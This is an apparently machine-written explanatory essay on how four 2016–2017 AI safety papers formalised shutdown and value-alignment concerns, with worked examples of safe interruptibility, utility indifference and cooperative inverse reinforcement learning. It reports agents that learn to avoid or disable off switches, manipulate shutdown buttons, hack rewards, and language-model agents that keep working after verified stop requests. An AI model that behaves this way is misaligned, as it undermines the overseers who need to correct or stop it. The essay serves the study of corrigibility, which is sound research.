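# How four AI safety papers of 2016–2017 put long-term concerns into the standard formalisms of machine learning conferences

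## The concerns, the conferences and the formal vocabulary

In 2016 and 2017, three established AI conferences accepted four papers motivated partly by long-term risk from advanced AI. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared the same year at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS). *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* appeared at NIPS that year. All four were in the main track, a conference's central peer-reviewed programme, rather than in workshops. They got there by restating an informal safety concern as a formal problem that a research community already knew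 how to judge.

### Two worries

One worry is that a machine will pursue an objective its makers stated wrongly. The usual shorthand is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early modern statement of the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, then turned to cases where the machine's score was the wrong thing to maximise. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he realised he should have halted it months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted.

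Wiener's warning applied to machines that act too fast and irrevocably for anyone to interfere once they have started. Before starting such a machine, he wrote, people need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. A wrong objective is therefore most dangerous where nobody can intervene, but Wiener doubted that people would act in time even where they could. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal from them about his position.

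The other worry is about human intervention, such as switching a machine off. Alan Turing mentioned this possibility in a 1951 BBC radio talk, in a passage that *The Off-Switch Game* quotes near its start. Even if we could keep intelligent machines subservient, Turing said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He did not say that a machine would resist being switched off, an argument that came much later.

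*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), appeared in the 2008 proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the number goes up the more chess the robot plays. Because the robot can't play chess while it is off, any action that lets people turn it off scores very low, and a robot that picks the highest-scoring action will act to prevent being turned off. The robot doesn't have to fear death for this to happen, and the same argument applies to almost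 any goal that takes time to achieve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving their final ones. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeated the case at length, and a summary published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, puts self-preservation and the preservation of one's goals first on his list of intermediate goals.

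*The Off-Switch Game* records that some people disagreed, holding that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programmed self-preservation into it. Much of the disagreement depends on what sort of machine one has in mind. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that predicts the effects of its actions and chooses among them. A simpler system that only repeats previously rewarded actions might also end up avoiding its off switch, but showing this would require a separate argument about how the system learns.

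### Formal versions before 2016

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been working on the mathematics of shutdown for years before it reached a main track. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI's obvious answer is to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed to remove the reason for doing so. Let a random event decide whether the explosives go off, and take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that event. Call the ones with an explosion $E_1$ and the ones without $E_0$, and write $U(\cdot)$ for the average utility of each set. Worlds without an explosion keep their old utility $u$. Worlds with one get a corrected utility:

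$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The two averages are now equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion.

Two papers took the idea further in January 2015, at a workshop on AI and ethics attached to the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (apparently the paper that Orseau and Armstrong cite as "Utility indifference"), dealt with agents that learn their values from people. His example is an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, thinks each is equally likely to be the right thing to do, and may ask which it is. If the agent judges its future conduct by its present values, which are split evenly between the two, asking is worth 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Learning values differs from learning facts because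 the agent's existing values give it an interest in what it learns.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the title word for the broader goal of an agent that lets its makers correct it or switch it off without resisting. They studied a small model of the problem in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. The task is to combine them so that the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues $U_N$.

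A fixed payoff for shutting down fails. If it is too low, the agent will pay to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that they press it. Soares and colleagues then tried a version of Armstrong's correction, adding to the shutdown payoff a term that depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

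They proved that this agent will accept no loss in normal utility, however small, merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. Unfortunately, this also means it will accept no loss to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not make even a small effort to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, its expected value rises to 10. This happens because, when the button is pressed, the correction gives the agent the value it would expect if the button were not pressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button always means heads. The authors concluded that the problem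 was wide open.

The shutdown concern already had definitions and theorems before any of the four conference papers, so for shutdown at least, the translation of 2016 and 2017 was partly a move from one formal language to another. *Corrigibility* did not deal with learning. Its agent starts out knowing the probability of every observation and computes the best action exactly, and the paper contains no algorithm that a machine learning researcher could run or check for convergence. Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would "look nothing like" theirs.

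Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made a similar move for a wider set of worries. Writing in June 2016 from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, they took as their subject "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They listed five research problems and sorted them by cause:

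- The designers chose the wrong objective: avoiding side effects, and avoiding reward hacking (high scores earned through loopholes).
- The objective is right but too expensive to evaluate often: scalable supervision.
- The system behaves badly while it learns: safe exploration, and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training).

The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a household cleaning robot. Safe exploration, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells it, means that a robot trying out quicker ways to mop should not put the mop into an electrical outlet. The list of five problems keeps almost all of the worry that Wiener illustrated with the sorcerer's apprentice, but it does not include resistance to shutdown. The list cannot have been a model for all four papers, since *Safely Interruptible Agents* was already on the programme when UAI met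 that same June. *Concrete Problems* is more closely tied to the last of the four, the 2017 paper on human preferences, because Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both.

### What a main track is

In computer science, a full conference paper counts as a finished publication, much as a journal article does in other fields. Workshops are smaller meetings held beside the conference, where people often present early or speculative work. Of the three venues, UAI specializes in reasoning and decisions under uncertainty, while IJCAI covers all of artificial intelligence. NIPS was already the leading machine learning conference, along with the smaller ICML.

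Reviewers for tracks like these conventionally judge a paper's technical soundness, novelty, significance to the field and clarity. A concern about superintelligent machines can help or hurt the case for significance, depending on the reviewer. It cannot help with soundness, which reviewers can judge only from a definition, a proof or an experiment. As a small example of how a formalized concern is classified, the IJCAI proceedings list *The Off-Switch Game* under agent theories and models, coordination and cooperation, and cooperative games.

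### The vocabulary, in one warehouse

A simplified version of a robot example from Orseau and Armstrong illustrates most of the terms the four papers share. At each time step the robot is in one of two *states*, inside a warehouse or outside it. Inside, it can take one of two *actions*, sorting boxes for a *reward* of 0.6 or going outside for a reward of 0. Once outside, it can carry boxes for a reward of 1 for each step it stays there. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

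A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *discount*, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total one can expect from following it:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

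With $\gamma = 0.9$, sorting boxes forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Going out and carrying boxes forever is worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the best policy is to go out. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 1.2 and 1, so the best policy is to stay in. A problem like this, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, is called a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

Suppose next that the robot cannot tell from inside whether it is raining, and that boxes carried in the rain earn nothing. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over what it cannot see. If it must choose once and for all, and the rain either lasts or never comes, then going out is worth 9 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of rain and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. That beats sorting only if p is below one third. An MDP with a hidden part is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In *Cooperative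 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *The Off-Switch Game*, the hidden part is what a human wants.

Game theory applies when there is a second decision-maker. Suppose the robot's owner works beside it for a single step and both receive the same payoff. The payoff is 1.6 if one sorts and the other carries, 1 if both carry, and 0.6 if both sort. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. The robot's best response is to carry if the owner sorts and to sort if the owner carries. The game is cooperative because they share a payoff, but they can still choose the same task if neither knows what the other will do.

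### Questions and evidence

Each paper can be described by the concern it started from, the formal object it substituted for that concern, what it proved or measured about that object, and what it left out. *Corrigibility*, for example, started from the concern that an AI system might resist shutdown, and substituted a utility function made from two others. Its theorems show that one natural way of combining the two removes some bad incentives and creates others. The paper left out learning and took a specification of "shut down" as given, which Soares and colleagues admitted was unrealistic.

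Readers can easily overlook what a paper leaves out once its theorem is published. Yudkowsky (2017), who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, praised *Safely Interruptible Agents* as groundbreaking in the encyclopedia-style entry *Interruptibility*, but complained of "uninformed media coverage" that presented the paper as having solved the general problem of AIs that resist being switched off.

The formal content of the papers answers most of these questions. Evidence of how the authors translated the concerns into formal terms, and how reviewers responded, has to come from the wording of abstracts and introductions, the authors' statements elsewhere, the reviews that NIPS published for its accepted papers, and an early draft of the cooperative game paper compared with its final version. The wording shows what the authors presented to reviewers but little about their reasons. Their statements elsewhere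 are better evidence of those reasons, but were often made to a different audience. Public reviews exist only for the two NIPS papers, and a change between drafts seldom shows who asked for it.

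## Resistance to shutdown recast as a question about learning algorithms

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, moved the problem of shutdown into reinforcement learning. Unlike the agent in *Corrigibility*, a learning agent can come to avoid shutdown without calculating what it would lose, because it has received low rewards in situations where people interrupt it.

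Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with the warehouse robot, which should go out because carrying boxes pays 1 a step and sorting them only 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, which pays nothing. Suppose that each step outside has an even chance of ending this way, and that the discount is 0.9. The value $V$ of being outside is then

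$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9V) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.9 \times 0.9V)$$

where the last term covers being carried in and spending a step going out again. This gives $V \approx 3.45$, so setting out from indoors is worth about 3.1. Without the interruptions it was worth 9. Sorting is still worth 6, so the robot learns to stay inside.

The reward correctly reflects the designers' goal of having the robot carry boxes. The bias comes from the operator's interventions, which the robot learns about just as it learns about walls and doors. If the robot could reach its own red button, the same process could teach it to disable the button. It could also teach a robot to seek interruptions, if they tended to leave it where it could get more reward.

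The obvious remedy of deleting every episode that contains an interruption can itself bias the agent's estimates. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives an example in which an agent chooses between action *b*, worth $\gamma/2$, and action *a*, worth $\gamma/3$. Action *a* leads to a fork where one branch gives a reward of 2/3 and the operator always interrupts on the other. Once the interrupted episodes are deleted, the data contain only the rewarded branch, and the estimate for *a* doubles to $2\gamma/3$. The agent then prefers *a*, which is the worse action and the one that leads to interruptions.

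### An interruption as a policy

Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the agent for what it lost through an intervention. Orseau and Armstrong instead changed what counts as the agent's own behaviour. In their framework, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to follow a different policy without altering the task or the agent's observations, so the agent's records look as if it chose those actions itself.

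In the warehouse, this would mean replacing the person who carries the robot indoors with a signal that makes the robot drive itself in. The robot would then record that it went out, carried some boxes and came back, and it would have no evidence that going outside leads to being carried indoors.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function $I(h)$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for every history $h$ of actions and observations, according to whether the situation calls for an interruption. The robot may be on the verge of a cliff, for example, or an operator may have sent a signal by remote control.
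- The sequence $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of an interruption at each time $t$.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion.

Together they turn any base policy $\pi$, meaning whatever the agent has learned so far, into an interruptible policy, which is a mixture of the two:

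$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

If $\theta_t I(h)$ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise.

Orseau and Armstrong note that $I$ and $\theta$ describe how likely the agent is to obey once someone has pressed the button, not how likely a person is to press it, so both are part of the agent. The button, the cable and the operator remain part of the environment, and the scheme does not protect them.

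### A bias that vanishes

A reinforcement learning agent would normally aim for the policy that earns the most reward given that interruptions will continue. Orseau and Armstrong call this policy *int-optimal* and reject it as a goal because it keeps the robot indoors. They want an agent that still acts as if it will never be interrupted again, even after many interruptions.

Their definition can be put as a thought experiment. Let the agent learn under interruptions until time $t$, then switch the interruptions off for good. Compare what the agent's base policy $\pi$ would earn from that point with what the best possible policy, $\pi^\mu$, would earn from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap vanishes as $t$ grows:

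$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V_t^{\text{INT}^\theta(\pi),\,\pi^\mu} - V_t^{\text{INT}^\theta(\pi),\,\pi} \right] = 0$$

The first superscript on each value is the policy that produced the history, and the second is the policy that takes over. The strong version of the definition requires the gap to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. In both versions, the condition has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence $\theta_t$ that tends to 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) took this single-agent definition as its starting point for several learners at once.

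The cap $\theta_t$ must stay below 1 because agents need to explore. If an interruption were certain in some state, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not learn their value. But people also want the button to work, so $\theta_t$ has to approach 1 over time.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that these demands are compatible if the agent's probability of obeying interruptions rises slowly enough. In one of their schedules, on the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and ignores an interruption with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. If there are $m$ actions, the agent tries each one with probability at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to try every action infinitely often. If the chance of ignoring an interruption shrank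 like $1/n$ instead, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the agent might eventually stop trying some action. With $c' = 1$, an agent on its 10,000th visit to a state still ignores an interruption with probability 1/100.

A two-state example with a discount of 0.5 shows how an int-optimal agent fails the definition. The agent starts in state $s_1$, where action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in $s_1$, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and takes it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action *a* again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives no reward.

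Without interruptions, always taking *a* is best and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in $s_1$ is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Once $\theta$ reaches 0.5, always trying to take *a* is worth at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75$$

This estimate is generous because it counts only the first possible interruption and assumes full reward afterwards. The int-optimal agent therefore stays in $s_1$, where nobody interrupts it. If the interruptions stopped, it would still earn 1.8 when it could earn 2. This gap never closes, so the agent fails even the weak version.

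The optimal policy $\pi^\mu$ passes trivially because it is the standard of comparison. Designers could therefore train an agent without interruptions and add the interruption scheme afterwards. The paper addresses the harder case of an agent that people need to interrupt while it is still learning.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, both move the entry for the state and action just used slightly towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. They differ in how they value the next state.

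| Algorithm | Target for $Q(s,a)$ | Next action $a'$ | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ | the best one in the table | Yes |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$ | the one the agent actually takes | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$ | one drawn from the agent's base policy | Yes |

In the two-state example, Q-learning values $s_2$ by its best action, which is worth 2 however often the operator interrupts. In $s_1$, its estimate for *a* converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and its estimate for *b* to 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent still prefers *a*. Interruptions change which estimates the agent updates, but not the values they converge to.

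Sarsa values $s_2$ by what the agent does there, which is increasingly the forced action *b*. As $\theta$ tends to 1, its estimate for taking *a* in $s_1$ falls to at most 1.5, compared with 1.8 for staying put, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state in which people interrupt it.

Safe-Sarsa repairs this by changing one term in Sarsa's table update. In place of the action forced by the interruption, the update uses one drawn from the agent's own base policy. The agent's estimates then converge to the same values as those of a Sarsa agent that is never interrupted.

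Orseau and Armstrong explain the difference between the two standard algorithms with a distinction that reinforcement learning researchers already used. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of the best behaviour while following some other behaviour. Sarsa is *on-policy*, and learns the value of the behaviour it follows. Treating an interruption as another policy that the agent sometimes follows turns the question of whether the agent will learn to avoid its off switch into one about off-policy convergence, for which the field already had theorems. The proof for Q-learning is a few lines long and rests mostly on a convergence result from the 1990s.

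In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), including Orseau, tested the prediction on two newer algorithms that use neural networks. Their agent has to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One cell on the way has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a short detour to press a button that disables this interruption. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruption, as the theory predicted.

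To get this result, the researchers had to change Rainbow slightly so that when an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", Rainbow recorded "up". Had it recorded "left", its data would have shown that moving left in that cell often gets the agent nowhere, and it would have treated the interruption as part of the task. The guarantee therefore depends on which action is recorded as well as on the choice of algorithm.

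### An agent with unlimited computing power

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether safe interruptibility was possible under much weaker assumptions. The natural candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and plans optimally given its beliefs about which one it is in. But AIXI stops exploring too soon, and Orseau had already proved that it does not always come to act optimally, even on average.

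They turned instead to an agent that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had constructed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* to fix this problem. The agent works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. It occasionally interrupts this with bursts of random actions, which become rarer but longer over time.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computer can run an agent with such a guarantee, including this one. For any policy that a computer can run, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy would choose. This environment is computable because the policy is, and the policy never receives any reward in it.

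Interruptions are a problem for this agent because they can cut short the bursts of random exploration that expose a wrong model of the world. With the original rate of exploration, $\theta_t$ could rise only as fast as $1 - 1/\log(\log t)$, which Orseau and Armstrong found "unsatisfyingly slow". They made the agent explore more often, so that $\theta_t$ could rise as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. After a million steps, the modified agent obeys about 93% of interruption signals, compared with about 62% on the slower schedule.

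"Safely Interruptible Agents" then proves that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The agent only moves forward through its list of models and never passes the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model. If that model were wrong in a way that kept reducing the agent's reward, some finite sequence of actions would expose the error, and the agent is certain to carry out that sequence uninterrupted eventually. It would then have to drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

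### How far the counterexample goes

Orseau and Armstrong cite Omohundro and Bostrom for the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. They offer this theorem as a "counter-example" and write that their agent "will not try to prevent a human operator" from repeatedly forcing it to follow a suboptimal policy.

The theorem refutes the claim that intelligence alone must lead to resistance. The agent can learn any deterministic computable environment and plan in it with unlimited computation, yet it can still learn to act as if nobody were going to interrupt it. But the theorem does not refute Omohundro's weaker claim that such drives appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them, because Orseau and Armstrong designed their agent to counteract them.

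The theorem also doesn't refute Omohundro's reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (January 2016), Omohundro reduced the argument about the chess robot to a single conditional, that an agent should try to stay on if being switched off would keep it from its goal. The uncomputable agent never reaches that conclusion because it plans as if it will choose all its future actions itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such agents as optimising a hypothetical objective, and extends the idea to agents whose reward function people may change. Omohundro's argument does not apply to agents of this kind, but they also have no reason to protect the mechanism through which people correct them. Soares and colleagues had found the same indifference with their utility functions.

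It is also a stretch to read "safely interruptible" as "will not try to prevent" interruptions. The agent has no motive to destroy the operator's remote control to avoid interruption, but it may still crush the remote because the remote lies on the shortest route to some boxes, or during a burst of random actions. Nobody can interrupt the agent after that, yet it still satisfies the definition, which only compares its later rewards with the best available from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter had noticed a similar weakness in their own standard of optimality. An agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" state counts as optimal once it is there, because no policy could do better.

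Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the result does not extend to advanced AI. The first is that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an AI that foresees being switched off before it has ever been interrupted. This seems less damaging to the uncomputable agent than it first appears, because that agent looks ahead using a model of the world without interruptions. The second reason, which is harder to answer, is that an AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. Orseau and Armstrong's agent cannot face this choice, because their formalism does not treat its code as part of the environment. A real machine's hardware is part of the world it is learning about, and the theorem does not cover an agent whose model of the world includes that hardware.

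Later papers added qualifications. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach requires a set of states that excludes the agent and its shutdown signals. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some language-model agents kept working even after verifying that a stop request was genuine.

### What the formal version leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning algorithm could be made safely interruptible. They were unsure about policy search, which adjusts a whole policy according to the total reward it earns. Policy search need not keep a table of values for the next state, so it may have no equivalent of the term they replaced in Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that methods that directly maximise total reward take interruptions into account. In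 their experiments one such method, evolution strategies, learned to disable the off switch. Q-learning did not, but it failed a companion test in which the agent can drink whisky that makes its later moves erratic. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it learned as if it would always control its own actions.

The guarantees are also asymptotic, so they put no limit on how long the bias may last. A robot that avoided the rain for years before learning not to would still meet the definition. The guarantees also do not cover interruptions that the agent ought to plan for. If the operator switches the robot off at two o'clock every night, it should not resist, but it should not be halfway through a delicate job either. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought this case might need "a completely different solution".

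"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the operator "has designed a correct reward function for the task", and addresses only how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. This is its largest omission and the one it states most openly. The assumption sets aside the King Midas worry that the reward itself may be wrong. It also means that the operator needs the red button mainly while the agent has not yet learned the task well. On the paper's schedules, that is when $\theta_t$, the probability that the agent obeys the interruption signal, is lowest.

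If the reward is wrong, the theorems still hold, but the agent converges on the best way to pursue the wrong goal. The operator can keep stopping it, but each time it will resume as before. People usually stop a machine for a reason, and a safely interruptible agent learns nothing about that reason from the interruption.

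## Value alignment recast as a cooperative game

Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016), all at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in the other conference paper of that year, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked how a robot could serve a person whose reward function nobody has written down. They called the problem of making a machine's objective agree with what the people it serves want *value alignment*.

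"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with Wiener's warning and King Midas, then gives an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump out the dirt and clean it up again.

### Why watching is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell helped to found in the late 1990s, infers the reward function a person is pursuing from her behaviour, so she does not have to write down a formula for what she wants. This suggests a simple solution to value alignment, in which a robot watches a person, infers her reward function and then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this idea.

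A robot should not adopt a person's reward function as its own. If it watches someone in the morning, it will infer that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. What it learns about her then changes how it pursues that objective, but not the objective itself.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts optimally, as if no robot were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption *demonstration by expert*. But making one cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot the task. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself. Standard IRL doesn't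 allow for any of this, because it treats the robot as a passive observer.

### The game

The proposed replacement is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Formally, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
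- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is a set of possible reward parameters. Each parameter $\theta$ stands for one thing the human might want.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the reward parameter, and $\gamma$ is the discount.

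The human observes $\theta$ at the start and the robot does not, although both know $P_0$. At every step, both observe the state, choose their actions and then observe each other's choice. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it has to work out $\theta$ from what the human does.

The human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot will earn her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because it receives the same reward she does. The game's definition does not separately require either behavior.

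An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant that infers a person's hidden goal, but the model treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent her reasons for teaching the assistant. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits both works with introducing what researchers now call assistance games.

The definition deals with the King Midas worry by stipulation. Since the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the robot cannot have a different purpose from hers, though it can be mistaken about what hers is. The same four authors applied this idea to the off switch a year later. The theorems in the 2016 paper are about how hard the game is to solve and how the human should behave in it. None of them bounds the harm a mistaken robot could do. The paper closes by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but it contains no theorem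 about convergence.

### One planner in place of two

An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for each player that together give the highest expected reward. Finding such a pair is usually very hard when the players see different things, because each has to reason about what the other may have seen and what the other believes in turn. The general problem is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, and the known algorithms for solving it take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

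A CIRL game is simpler because the human's preferences, $\theta$, are the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a construction by Nayyar and colleagues that replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do. It does not know $\theta$, so it gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips if you prefer paperclips", which she applies to her own preferences.

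The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing an ordinary POMDP. The paper's first theorem is that this POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter, and that the coordinator can match the reward of any policy pair in the original game. A warehouse with two states and three possible reward functions would have six hidden states, however long the game lasted. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's private observation history, which grows at every step.

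The robot's belief about $\theta$ is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything from the past that matters for acting well. An optimal policy in a POMDP depends only on the current belief, and the coordinator and the robot hold the same belief because they have seen the same things. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which the robot acts only on the current state and its belief, and the human acts on those two things and $\theta$.

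Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the POMDP "may still be very challenging", partly because the coordinator has so many instructions to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the number as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$. In its example, a human and a robot cook together, and at each step each can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. The coordinator has $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ possible instructions when there are two possible recipes, and 16,384 when there are six.

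Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor. Because the human knows everything, including $\theta$, a planner can calculate her best action for each recipe directly from the robot's plan, without trying every rule she might follow. In a test with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. Early work on assistance games handled about ten reward parameters or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* handles about $10^{400}$.

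### Paperclips and staples

The paper's best-known result concerns *apprenticeship learning*, in which a robot first learns from a person's demonstration and then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. They show that, because the robot learns nothing more once it is working alone, it does best by maximising reward for the average $\theta$ in its belief.

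In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

An expert demonstrator maximizes her reward on her own turn. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees her make two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Ninety staples would then be worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees her make one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each,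 because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

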